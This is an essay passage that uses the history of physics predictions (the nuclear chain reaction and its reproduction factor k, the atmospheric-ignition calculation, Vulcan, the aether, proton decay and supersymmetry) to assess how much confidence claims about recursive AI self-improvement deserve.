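The nuclear chain reaction is the closest parallel to self-improvement, because both are feedback loops with a threshold. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if an element released more than one neutron for each neutron it absorbed, the reaction could sustain itself and perhaps drive a bomb. According to *Leo Szilard*, a short biography from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, he suspected beryllium was such an element and found little support for a large research project.

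Physicists had reason to be cautious. Szilard's 1934 patent application described a reactor in some detail, but he didn't know which element would fuel it, and beryllium, one candidate, does not work. His idea met none of Dawid's criteria, though it correctly described what would happen if a suitable element existed. In December 1938, after another candidate had failed, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

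That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that uranium nuclei split when they absorb neutrons. Szilard heard the news in January 1939 and cancelled his withdrawal. He expected the fragments to give off neutrons. Enrico Fermi had the same idea, but he called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what that meant, put it at 10 percent. On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group found them with a different experiment.

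This still did not show that a chain reaction was possible, because neutrons can be lost in many ways, such as escaping from the uranium or being absorbed without causing fission. In 1939, Szilard and Fermi tested uranium in water, which slows neutrons down and makes them more likely to cause fission, and found that the uranium gave off more neutrons than it absorbed. They believed this mixture would sustain a chain reaction until a visitor, George Placzek, pointed out that the water was absorbing too many neutrons. Szilard then turned to graphite instead.

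### What k measures

The physicist Henry Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, that the whole undertaking depended on the reproduction factor k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. For example, k is 1.05 if 100 neutrons lead to 105, and 0.99 if they lead to 99.

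Small differences in k compound with each generation. After 100 generations at 1.05, the original 100 neutrons grow to about 13,000, while at 0.99 only 37 are left. The reaction therefore runs away with any k above 1, until something lowers k, and dies out with any k below 1.

Researchers can measure k without starting a runaway reaction. Suppose a steady source feeds neutrons into a pile of uranium and graphite. Each source neutron leads to an average of k neutrons in the next generation, then k², then k³, so the total, counting the original, is 1/(1 − k). That is about 8 neutrons for every one from the source when k is 0.87, and 50 when k is 0.98. The total keeps rising as k approaches 1, but while k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out once the source is removed.

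Fermi's group used this effect at Columbia University. Starting in the summer of 1941, they built graphite blocks about eight feet across with roughly seven tons of uranium oxide inside, put a neutron source near the bottom, and counted neutrons at different heights. The count fell exponentially with distance from the source. They used the rate of the fall to calculate k for an infinitely large pile of the same design, which would lose no neutrons through its sides. The figures below come from Smyth, who gives two values for oxide piles in the final design. The table shows the higher one.

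| When | Uranium in the pile | k for an infinite pile |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Commercial oxide, 2 to 5 percent impurities | 0.87 |
| May 1942 | Purer oxide, under 1 percent impurities | 0.98 |
| July 1942 | Highly purified oxide | 1.007 |
| Late 1942 | Best oxide design | 1.04 |
| Late 1942 | Metal | 1.07 |

When Fermi reported the first of these values, everyone agreed that purer materials and a better arrangement would raise it, but nobody could be certain that it would go above 1. By the end of 1941 physicists understood the theory of the slow chain reaction almost completely, but they did not have accurate constants or good materials until a year later.

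### The Chicago pile

In the autumn of 1942 the group built a full-sized pile in a squash court at the University of Chicago, one layer of graphite bricks at a time. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how they tracked its approach to the threshold. Every night they left indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this radioactivity. The result would stay constant if k for an infinite pile were exactly 1, and would fall to zero as the pile became self-sustaining.

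| Layers built | Activity of the foil (counts per minute) | Radius squared / activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the values at layers 25 and 36 reaches zero at about layer 49 or 50. A line through the values at layers 45 and 51 reaches zero at layer 54, and a line through the last two rows reaches zero at layer 56, where the pile did become self-sustaining. The forecasts became more accurate as the pile grew, and the early ones predicted the threshold too soon, which was the safer error.

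On 2 December 1942 the group pulled out the last strip of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and the reaction grew by itself. This was nine years after Szilard's idea and not quite four years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery. Fermi calculated that the true k for an infinite pile was only 0.003 or 0.004 higher than measurements on smaller piles had implied. The group had allowed for a larger error in the other direction by planning a taller pile and building the pile inside a fabric tent, so that they could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons, if k fell short.

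With the cadmium removed, k for the actual pile was about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. At that k, a doubling takes more than 1,100 generations. The doubling took as long as a minute only because about 1 percent of the neutrons from fission come out late, some by a hundredth of a second and some by as much as a minute. Smyth explains that these late neutrons make a pile easy to control as long as k is no more than about 1 percent above 1. So k determines whether the reaction grows, but people's ability to control that growth also depends on the time between generations.

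### How k differs from r

Both r in AI research and k in a chain reaction have a threshold at 1, but the thresholds separate different outcomes. A reaction dies out if k is below 1, while AI progress continues if r is below 1, with each doubling taking longer than the last. A chain reaction with a constant k above 1 grows by the same percentage in every generation, as AI progress would if r were exactly 1. For AI progress to accelerate beyond that, r must be above 1, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

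The two cases differ even more in their measurements. The small piles contained the same kinds of uranium and graphite as the large one, in the same arrangement, and differed mainly in size. The physicists could correct for size because they had a tested theory of how neutrons leak out of a pile. Their prediction was several hundredths above 1, with an error of less than half a hundredth. Forethought's researchers had no tested theory for applying estimates of r to AI systems on fixed hardware, and their adjusted estimates ranged from 0.5 to 2.

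AI research today may be something like a sub-critical pile, because AI systems contribute to the work while people still supply the rest. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback at this stage is real but too weak to sustain acceleration, like the k of 0.87 that Fermi's group measured. But Fermi's group knew why their value was low and that removing impurities would raise it. It is much less clear that the feedback in AI will keep getting stronger as people do less of the research, since a shortage of compute or good ideas could limit it.

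### Would the bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested another possible runaway reaction. The heat of a fission bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air around it, and if this released enough energy to heat the neighboring air, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that this was very unlikely. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who recalled that they had wanted further experiments to make sure.

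Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe the calculation that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up in 1946. Burning can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, so the three calculated both rates at a range of temperatures.

The gain depends on how often nitrogen nuclei fuse and how much energy each fusion releases. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that two nuclei react whenever they touch. In a second version, they allowed for the electrical repulsion that usually keeps slow nuclei from touching. They also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic likely outcome, and that all of this energy stayed in the nearby air.

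The energy is lost mainly when hot nuclei pass it to the electrons around them, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The three physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. It was above 1 at every temperature, even with the generous assumptions about fusion, so the burning would always go out.

The safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, which worried them. But to heat a large enough ball of air to dangerous temperatures, a fission bomb would have had to use up more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium with perfect efficiency. In a ball that large, the X-rays would also collide with electrons on their way out and carry off extra energy, a loss the main calculation left out.

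The calculation was trustworthy mainly because the physicists used a value that was almost certainly too high for the one number they didn't know, so an error there would mean the air was safer than they thought. They had good theories of how electrons radiate and of how electrical repulsion keeps nuclei apart, and George Gamow and Teller had used the same method in 1938 to calculate reaction rates in stars.

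The calculation partly met two of Dawid's criteria. Its method had a track record in astrophysics, and the three had looked for other ways the air might burn, including reactions between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour. They admitted that some less simple kind of burning remained a distant possibility, and that their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

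The first bomb test, in New Mexico in July 1945, came before both the report and the measurements. It did not ignite the air, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have been left to record the opposite result. The later measurements don't have this problem. By the early 1950s, whether a bomb could ignite the air had become a more important question, because hydrogen bombs would release up to a thousand times as much energy as the first fission bombs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to study such reactions, without telling the experimenters directly what the data was for. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

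In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), Michael Wiescher says that people at the time did not know how reliable their models were, although the models turned out to be pretty good. He adds that they overlooked a reaction in which neutrons from the bombs turned atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, bomb tests had doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the air. The omission did not affect whether the air would burn, but it shows that a careful list of reactions can still miss one.

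To make an argument of the same kind, a sceptic about self-improvement would have to choose assumptions that favour acceleration and still get an r below 1. The present estimates don't allow this, because even moderately favourable assumptions put r above 1. A supporter would have to show that r stays above 1 under assumptions chosen to make it low, and nobody has done that either.

### What the four predictions rested on

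| Prediction | Established theory | Measured before the decisive test | Years from idea to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson | The rest of the standard model | Particle masses | 48 |
| Gravitational waves | General relativity | Shrinking orbit of a pulsar | About 100 |
| Chain reaction | Behaviour of neutrons in matter | k in smaller piles | 9 |
| No ignition of the air | Radiation and repulsion between nuclei | Nothing on nitrogen fusion | 3 |

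In every case physicists relied on established theory, measured constants, or both. Dawid's criteria help explain their confidence in the Higgs boson and gravitational waves, but both predictions extended theories that had already passed demanding tests. The prediction of a chain reaction depended much more on measurement. Its theory was well developed by the end of 1941, but the outcome was still uncertain because nobody had yet observed a k above 1. For the ignition problem, physicists lacked the crucial constant and used a cautious bound instead.

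For recursive self-improvement, no one has measured r under the conditions that matter or established a bound that places it above or below 1. The argument is closest to the one for a nuclear chain reaction between the discovery of fission and the summer of 1942, when physicists knew that fission occurred and what it would take to make a chain reaction run away. Even then, physicists had better evidence, because they could build a small pile and measure k directly.

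## Physics predictions that looked well supported and failed

Physicists have also trusted predictions that later failed, and their reasons were sometimes much like those for expecting the Higgs boson and gravitational waves. Astronomers spent decades searching for a planet inside Mercury's orbit, and nineteenth-century physicists were sure that light travelled through a medium called the aether. More recently, experimenters have looked for decaying protons and supersymmetric particles and found neither. Each of these predictions seemed to meet at least one of Dawid's criteria.

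### Neptune and Vulcan

By the mid-1840s, Uranus was more than an arcminute (about a thirtieth of the Moon's apparent width) from its position predicted from Newton's theory, even after astronomers had accounted for the pull of the other known planets. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an undiscovered planet was also pulling on Uranus. He calculated where that planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of that position.

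Le Verrier was also a little lucky. He started from a rule of thumb about the spacing of the planets and calculated that Neptune's average distance from the Sun was about 36 times Earth's, when it is actually about 30 times. The error did no harm because the calculated planet and the real one happened to lie in nearly the same direction in the 1840s.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves around the Sun 38 arcseconds per century faster than the known planets could explain. (The modern figure is 43.) He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer then reported watching a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier accepted this as a sighting of the proposed planet, Vulcan. Two observers thought they saw it during the eclipse of 1878, but nobody could confirm their reports, and photographs of later eclipses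 showed no sign of it. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds without extra matter.

The case for Vulcan met Dawid's meta-inductive criterion about as well as one precedent allows, since the astronomer who proposed the planet had used the same theory and method successfully thirteen years before. It also did fairly well on the absence of alternatives. Astronomers considered a flattened Sun and a slight change to Newton's law, but neither was convincing, and nobody had yet thought of the correct explanation.

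In *Underdetermination at the frontier*, the blogger elsiejang1 applies this pair of cases to recursive self-improvement. Every prediction depends on secondary assumptions, such as the number of planets, as well as on a theory, so a scientist whose prediction fails can keep the theory and change an assumption. The blogger finds the same pattern in a January 2026 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which summarises a workshop on automating AI research. If someone who expects slow progress points out that AI models have trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, an opponent can blame the software that connects the models to the computer. If someone who expects fast progress points to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do, a sceptic can answer that those tasks are unusually easy to define and check. The workshop's main finding was that it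 will be hard to use evidence to decide between the two views in advance.

elsiejang1 concludes that nobody could have known beforehand which assumption to revise. That seems right about 1859, but Le Verrier's proposals had a virtue that replies in the AI debate often lack, because each told astronomers where to look. Suppose an astronomer had a credence of 0.8 in Vulcan and thought that a search during an eclipse had a 70 percent chance of finding it. One failed search should have lowered that credence to 0.55, and a second to 0.26. Blaming the software is equally respectable if the person who does so also predicts how much better the models will perform with better software. A sceptic who thinks that AI has only done the easy tasks should likewise name some that will stay hard.

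### The aether

Nineteenth-century physicists knew that light was a wave, and every other wave they knew of travelled through something. They concluded that a medium, the luminiferous aether, fills all of space. Nowry objects that Dawid's reasoning would have supported an aether theory, and this objection applies to more than Poincaré's version.

The aether seemed to show unexpected coherence. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell found that his equations for electricity and magnetism allowed waves that travel at the speed of light. This unified electricity, magnetism and optics, and Maxwell took the waves to be disturbances in the aether. Nowry adds that Hendrik Lorentz developed his aether theory to explain optical experiments, and that it later helped explain measurements of the electron's mass.

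Physicists disagreed about how the aether moves. George Stokes thought that Earth drags the nearby aether along completely. But the stars appear to shift by up to 20.5 arcseconds as Earth moves around the Sun, which would not happen if Stokes were right. Augustin-Jean Fresnel proposed that a moving transparent substance carries light along at a fraction 1 − 1/N² of its own speed, where N measures how much the substance slows light. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau sent light through flowing water, for which the fraction is 0.43, and measured an effect within 14 percent of what Fresnel's formula implies.

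In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the speed of light in different directions and found no sign that Earth was moving through an aether. Fresnel's aether theory could not explain this result, and Lorentz could explain it only by supposing that objects shrink in the direction of their motion, by about five parts in a billion at Earth's speed.

These competing theories all contained an aether, so comparing them could have shown physicists which kind of aether was most plausible, but not whether an aether existed.

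Nowry imagines worlds in which experiments stop at different dates, and argues that physicists in each world would use Dawid's criteria to endorse whichever aether theory was leading at the time. Fresnel's theory is a better example than Poincaré's, because Michelson and Morley's later result contradicted it. But much of its support came from Fizeau's measurement, which is ordinary experimental evidence. The theory also had the known defect of seeming to need a separate aether for each colour, since water slows different colours by different amounts.

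One failure, real or imagined, cannot refute criteria meant only to raise a theory's probability. The aether example is more useful for showing which part of a theory deserves credit for its success. Dawid has written that the wave equation was responsible for the success of aether theories, and that physicists could keep it and discard the medium. He thinks string theory is too tightly connected to divide this way. Nowry replies that the aether and the equations also looked inseparable until Einstein separated them. This is a good reply, because Maxwell's success was evidence for his equations, and physicists also treated it as evidence for the aether because they couldn't imagine the equations without it.

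Supporters of the self-improvement argument could make the same mistake. Growth models have some success in describing how human research effort raises productivity. That success is a reason to trust the models' equations, but not the further assumption that copies of an AI system can replace human researchers.

### Minimal SU(5) and the lifetime of the proton

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed minimal SU(5), the simplest grand unified theory, named after its symmetry. It groups quarks, which make up protons, with electrons and similar particles. Quarks can then turn into these other particles, so the theory predicts that protons eventually decay. Twelve extremely heavy particles cause this change, and the heavier they are, the longer a proton lasts.

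The theory seemed to meet two of Dawid's criteria. Physicists had recently unified electromagnetism with the weak force, which was an encouraging precedent. The known particles also fit the theory's groups exactly, which only about 3 percent of possible sets of particles would do.

By 1981 physicists generally expected protons to last about 10^30 years. A thousand tonnes of water contain about 3 × 10^32 protons, so roughly 300 should decay each year. In 1983 the Irvine-Michigan-Brookhaven experiment, which monitored a large tank of water in an Ohio salt mine, reported that it had found no evidence of proton decay and that the lifetime must be at least 1.9 × 10^31 years. *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0* (2020), which uses data from the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan, gives a lower limit of 2.4 × 10^34 years, 24,000 times the expected lifetime, for decay into a positron and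 a neutral pion, the main decay that minimal SU(5) predicts.

Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, argue that the predicted proton lifetime was much less certain than physicists believed. To calculate it, physicists had to extrapolate the strengths of the forces from measurable energies to energies about a trillion times higher, and assume that the unknown heavy particles there would hardly affect the result. The lifetime rises with the fourth power of the heavy particles' mass, so particles ten times heavier than expected would make protons last ten thousand times longer.

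The disappointment then made physicists too pessimistic about grand unification in general, although the experiments had ruled out only the simplest version. In 1993 Luis Lavoura and Lincoln Wolfenstein pointed out that theories with a larger symmetry, SO(10), easily allow proton lifetimes longer than the experimental limits.

### Supersymmetry and naturalness

Supersymmetry predicts a partner for every known kind of particle. If the symmetry were exact, the partners would have the same masses as the known particles and physicists would have found them long ago, so they must be heavier. Physicists developed the idea in the early 1970s for mathematical reasons and only later noticed that it might solve several other problems.

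One of these problems concerns the mass of the Higgs boson. In quantum theory, other particles contribute to the square of this mass, and their contributions grow with the square of the highest energy at which the theory applies. If the standard model applies up to the Planck scale, where the quantum effects of gravity become important, that energy is about 16 orders of magnitude above the energies typical of the weak force. The contributions would then be about 10^32 times larger than the total and would have to cancel almost perfectly, a coincidence physicists call unnatural.

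In supersymmetry the partners' contributions have the opposite sign, so most of the cancellation is automatic. The remainder depends on the partners' masses. As a rough guide, the difference between the squares of two partner masses must equal the square of the mass of the Z boson, a carrier of the weak force. The Z boson's mass is 0.091 TeV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass. Partner masses near 0.3 TeV require a coincidence of about one part in 11. At 1 TeV it is one part in 120, and at 3 TeV one part in 1,100. The naturalness argument therefore implies that the partners should not be much heavier than the Z boson.

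Supersymmetry also had successes that nobody had planned. In 1991 Ugo Amaldi and colleagues extrapolated new measurements of the strengths of the three forces to very high energies. The strengths met almost exactly at one energy, as grand unification requires, only when the calculation included supersymmetric partners. In many versions of the theory the lightest partner would be stable, making it a good candidate for dark matter. Supersymmetry also predicted that the Higgs boson would be fairly light, below about 0.15 TeV, and its mass turned out to be 0.125 TeV.

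This record is impressive by the criterion of unexpected coherence. It convinced many physicists that colliders would soon find the partners, but these successes did not imply that the partners were light enough for the Large Hadron Collider to find. The table gives approximate limits, mostly from Dawid and Wells.

| Argument for supersymmetry | How heavy the partners can be |
|---|---|
| Naturalness | Up to about 1 TeV, depending on how much coincidence one accepts |
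| Dark matter | A few TeV for the lightest partner |
| Mass of the Higgs boson | About 1,000 TeV in typical versions |
| Meeting of the force strengths | 1,000 to 1,000,000 TeV |

Only naturalness gave a strong reason to expect the partners within the collider's reach.

### What the Large Hadron Collider found

Greco (2026), in *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector*, writes that naturalness favoured supersymmetric partners of the gluon and the top quark light enough for the Large Hadron Collider to produce. The collider's two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, have found no supersymmetric particles. Greco reports that ATLAS has excluded gluinos, the gluon's partners, with masses up to 2.25 TeV and top squarks, the top quark's partners, up to 1.23 TeV. The highest limits in *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025) are 2.35 TeV for gluinos and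 1.45 TeV for top squarks. The ATLAS Collaboration (2026), in *Search for direct pair production of top squarks*, added data from 2022 and 2023 and raised its top squark mass limit for one type of decay by about 10 percent, to 1.06 TeV.

The collider produces fewer of the partners that do not interact through the strong force, so the mass limits on them are lower. For the partners of the photon and the W, Z and Higgs bosons, *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* gives limits of up to 1.23 TeV. A 2026 CMS paper, *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production*, extends an earlier limit on charginos, the electrically charged members of this group, by 0.32 TeV. For partners of the electron and muon, *Impact of quark flavor violating SUSY on h(125) decays* (2025) gives a limit of 0.7 TeV if the lightest partner is below 0.41 TeV.

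All these limits depend on assumptions about the other partners. *Impact of quark flavor violating SUSY on h(125) decays* notes that there is no limit on gluinos if the lightest partner is heavier than 1.55 TeV, and none on top squarks if it is heavier than 0.62 TeV. The usual assumptions can also make the limits too weak. Searches for the partners of light quarks often assume that gluinos are too heavy to affect the results. *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model* (2026) estimates that if gluinos are only one to three times as heavy as those partners, existing data exclude partner masses up to more than 2.4 TeV.

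Results from the Large Hadron Collider have refuted the confident expectation that it would find superpartners, but they have not refuted supersymmetry at higher energies. *Probing the Supersymmetric Grand Unified Theories with Anomaly Mediation* (2026) describes versions with gluino masses of several TeV. It estimates that a future collider with about seven times the energy could find gluinos with masses up to 11 or 17 TeV, depending on how they decay.

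Dawid and Wells calculate how much the null results should have changed a reasonable person's credence. Their imaginary observers differ mainly in how likely they think it is that nobody has thought of the right explanation.

| Observer | Credence before the collider results | After |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Neutral | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Pessimist | 0.22 | 0.19 |

These declines are surprisingly small, partly because the measured mass of the Higgs boson counts in favour of supersymmetry, and partly because Dawid and Wells define the hypothesis broadly. They include versions in which many of the partners are as heavy as 1,000 TeV, and give those versions half of the initial probability. Someone who had believed specifically in partners below 1 TeV should have lost much more confidence. The table covers whether supersymmetry exists somewhere in a wide range of energies, not whether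 physicists were right to expect it at this collider.

Rovelli thinks the failure to find supersymmetric particles should dramatically lower confidence in string theory too, because finding them would have raised it. He is right that confidence should fall, but how far depends on how firmly string theory predicted light superpartners, and it does not require them.

### How much of naturalness can Dawid's criteria rescue?

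The enormous numbers in the naturalness argument made it look stronger than it was. Dawid and Wells point out that once a coincidence is unlikely enough, making it even less likely adds almost no support for a proposed explanation, because the main alternative is then an explanation nobody has thought of. They assume that if supersymmetry is viable, the chance of such a large gap between the weak force and the Planck scale is about 1 in 32. If there is also a 1 percent chance that some unknown principle explains the gap, with or without supersymmetry, then the gap is only about four times as likely with supersymmetry as without it, even if the chance of an accidental cancellation is 1 in 10^32.

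A defender could still argue that past success justifies trust in naturalness, as Dawid's meta-inductive argument allows. Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, takes this defence seriously but argues that it works for only some of the ideas called "naturalness".

Sometimes "naturalness" refers to symmetry. The electron's small mass is natural in this sense because the theory would have more symmetry if the mass were zero, and this keeps quantum corrections to the mass small. Physicists also use the word for the expectation that low-energy physics should not depend on the details of physics at much higher energies. A third use is for a numerical score that measures how sensitive a prediction is to a theory's inputs. If the score is 100, changing an input by 0.01 percent changes the prediction by 1 percent. Physicists often treat a theory with a high score as implausible.

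Naturalness has had successes, including a correct limit on the mass scale of the charm quark. But Profumo attributes them to arguments about symmetry and sensitivity that had a definite basis in the theory. These successes are not evidence that a theory with a high score is improbable. The score changes with the choice of inputs, by a factor of forty in one dark-matter example. To convert it into a probability, physicists would need to know how the inputs vary across possible universes, and they can observe only one. On this view, Dawid's criteria can support the ideas about symmetry and energy scales, but not the claim that a universe with a high score is unlikely.

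The distinction is convincing, but it does not fully explain the failure at the collider, because one of the better-supported ideas also made the failed prediction. Profumo accepts that the expectation about energy scales was well founded for the Higgs boson, and that it pointed to new particles near 1 TeV. Profumo considers this an ordinary case of a reasonable expectation turning out wrong, and takes the sense of crisis that followed as a sign that physicists had trusted naturalness more than their reasons justified.

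### Where the errors lay

For both Vulcan and the aether, the correct explanation was one that nobody had yet thought of. When everyone searching for an alternative shares the same mistaken assumption, their failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. The acceleration claim has known rivals, and it may also have some that nobody has thought of. Its critics may likewise be overlooking some way around a shortage of compute.

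The physicists who calculated the proton's lifetime extrapolated from measurements of the forces at low energies. They assumed that nothing important would disturb the extrapolation and gave their answer far too small a margin of error. Estimates of r similarly extrapolate from research with growing compute to research on fixed hardware. Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 shows much of that uncertainty, but quoting only a value from the upper half as though it were a measurement would repeat the physicists' mistake.

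Supersymmetry may still be correct as a general idea, but physicists expected its particles at a mass scale that most of the theory's successes did not support. When the particles did not appear, supporters could consistently say they were heavier, because the theory had never fixed their masses. The claim that recursive self-improvement would cause an intelligence explosion is open to the same error, because evidence that AI improvements feed into further improvements is only weak evidence about how much progress would accelerate. Supporters who predict an explosion by a certain date can also postpone it, just as physicists raised their estimates of the particles' masses, unless they say beforehand how long a delay would count against them.

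## The argument from past success

Physicists had similar reasons for expecting the Higgs boson and light superpartners, but they found only the Higgs. How much weight such reasons deserve depends on how often they have led to correct predictions. Dawid includes this track record in his scheme through the meta-inductive argument, in which a theory gains support if similar theories in its field have usually passed their tests.

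### How a record sets the starting probability

In the worked example of a failed search, the reader began with a 0.3 probability that the theory had few possible rivals. The example didn't justify that number, but a field's track record could. If the field's theories have usually passed their tests, they probably had few rivals, because otherwise scientists would often have settled on a wrong one.

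Suppose the record justifies a starting probability of 0.7 and everything else in the example stays the same.

| Probability that rivals are few | Credence before the search | Credence after it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The record of past success raises the credence by 28 percentage points, and the failed search then adds about 8. A supporter who has only a failed search therefore lacks the larger part of the argument.

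Past success supports a new theory only if that theory resembles the earlier ones. Even if earlier theories in the field certainly had few rivals, a reader who starts at 0.3 must be at least 57 percent sure that the new theory is in the same position to reach 0.7. Dawid accepts that the argument is weak without some reason to think the new theory is in that position, and he takes that reason from the no-alternatives argument. The relevant precedents are therefore theories that scientists also trusted because a long search had found no rival.

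He adds that people have to learn from experience how far to trust such reasoning. No kind of non-empirical argument has succeeded every time for many generations. If one had, refusing to rely on it would be as irrational as refusing to step on bridges.

### Is the same evidence counted twice?

The philosopher Cristin Chall objected in 2018 that the argument counts a predecessor's successes twice. String theory has to reproduce everything the standard model gets right, so the measurements that confirmed the standard model are already part of the case for any successor, and citing them again as a record of past success adds no further support.

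According to Wolf, Dawid replied that the record is a different kind of evidence. It consists of facts about how well a research programme and its principles have worked, and neither the old theory nor the new one predicts those facts.

The reply seems right. Suppose two fields arrive at the same well-confirmed theory, one at the first attempt and the other after twenty failures. The same measurements support the theory in both fields, but the next untested idea deserves more trust in the first. To use this difference, a supporter has to supply the history of attempts, including the failed ones, and not just a list of the predecessor's successful predictions.

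Chall's objection does apply to one way of defending the self-improvement argument. The growth equation's fit to data on past research is ordinary evidence for the equation. A supporter who also cites that fit as the equation's track record is counting the same evidence twice.

### When past success transfers

Wolf thinks past success supports a new claim well in two situations. In the first, a confirmed theory needs the claim to fit the data, as the standard model needed the Higgs mechanism. In the second, the claim follows from a confirmed theory, as gravitational waves follow from general relativity. If the claim merely explains more, Wolf sees a good reason to work on it but not much reason to believe it.

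He draws this requirement from cosmic inflation. Around 1980, the physicist Alan Guth was studying what grand unified theories imply about the early universe when he found that space might have expanded exponentially for a very short time. This would solve two problems he had not set out to solve. One was why the radiation left over from the early universe has almost the same temperature in every direction, varying by about one part in 100,000. Without inflation, most of the regions it comes from could never have influenced one another. The other was why space is very nearly flat, although in the ordinary big bang theory any early curvature should have grown. Physicists soon noticed that inflation could also explain the origin of galaxies, since it would stretch tiny quantum fluctuations to enormous sizes. Satellites have since measured fluctuations of the expected kind.

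This is impressive by the criterion of unexpected coherence. Dawid and the philosopher C. D. McCoy argued that past success also supports inflation. Particle physicists had already been right about one field of the general type that inflation requires, the Higgs field, and cosmologists had successfully applied general relativity far beyond its tested range.

Wolf replies that the big bang theory doesn't need inflation, because it predicts the universe we see if the universe started out nearly uniform and nearly flat. To show that such a start is as improbable as it looks, physicists would need a probability distribution over possible starting conditions, and the proposed ones depend on arbitrary choices. Inflation is also a family of theories, with 74 simple versions in one survey, and it has rivals in which the universe contracted before it expanded. Wolf's assessment could change if astronomers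 detected gravitational waves from the early universe with properties that the big bang theory can't explain without inflation.

The acceleration claim falls under neither of Wolf's two situations. The growth equation fits the existing data whether r is above or below 1, so it neither requires nor implies acceleration. The case for cosmic inflation is stronger because the theory at least explains several precise measurements.

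### What separated the successes from the failures

The table compares the physics predictions discussed so far. The entries for Dawid's criteria are rough, and some criteria were met only in part.

| Prediction | Criteria met beforehand | Did a confirmed theory need or imply it? | Were the key numbers measured? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | Past success | Needed it | Yes | Found in 1846 |
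| Higgs boson | All three | Needed it | Yes | Found in 2012 |
| Gravitational waves | Past success | Implied it | Yes | Detected in 2015 |
| Nuclear chain reaction | None when proposed | Implied it, if k was above 1 | Yes, by 1942 | Achieved in 1942 |
| Air does not ignite | No alternatives, past success | Implied it | No, but bounded | Correct in 1945 |
| Vulcan | No alternatives, past success | Seemed to need it | Yes | Does not exist |
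| Aether | No alternatives, coherence | Seemed to need it | No | Abandoned |
| Proton lifetime of 10^30 years | Coherence, past success | No | Extrapolated | Ruled out in 1983 |
| Light superpartners | Coherence, past success | No | No | Not found |

The number of criteria met does not separate the successes from the failures, since each failed prediction met about two and the successful ones met anywhere from none to three. The next two columns separate them better. Every successful prediction was backed by a confirmed theory and depended on quantities that physicists had already measured or put a safe limit on. Neither was true of the predictions about protons and superpartners.

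Vulcan is a problem for Wolf's requirement. Under Newton's theory, the carefully measured discrepancy in Mercury's orbit implied unseen matter nearby, just as a discrepancy in Uranus's orbit had implied Neptune. Both planets would have met the requirement, but Vulcan does not exist. The requirement offers no protection when the confirmed theory is slightly wrong, as Newton's was so close to the Sun.

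Another weakness is that part of the third column's apparent success comes from hindsight. For the aether, a physicist in 1880 would have written "needed it" in that column. The word "seemed" is there only because Einstein later showed that the equations work without a medium. The measurement column is less open to this problem, since anyone can check at the time whether somebody has measured a number.

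On these two columns, the acceleration claim looks most like the prediction of the proton's lifetime. No confirmed theory needs or implies it, and researchers have extrapolated r from other conditions. But the nuclear chain reaction looked no better in 1933, when Szilard knew of no suitable element, so doing poorly on these columns now doesn't refute the claim.

### Why famous cases give no success rate

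It is tempting to divide the successes by the total and call the result a success rate. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, examines the reasoning behind this. If we know nothing about a new theory except which field it belongs to, we can treat it as a random pick from that field, and each earlier success or failure should then shift our estimate of its chances. For a reader who starts out thinking every possible success rate equally likely, the chance that the next theory succeeds after s successes in n tests is:

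(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The five successes in the table alone give an estimated success rate of 0.86, while all nine predictions give 0.55. If there were also ten forgotten failures, the estimate would fall to 0.29. None of these figures measures how reliable physicists are, because the table lists only famous or instructive cases.

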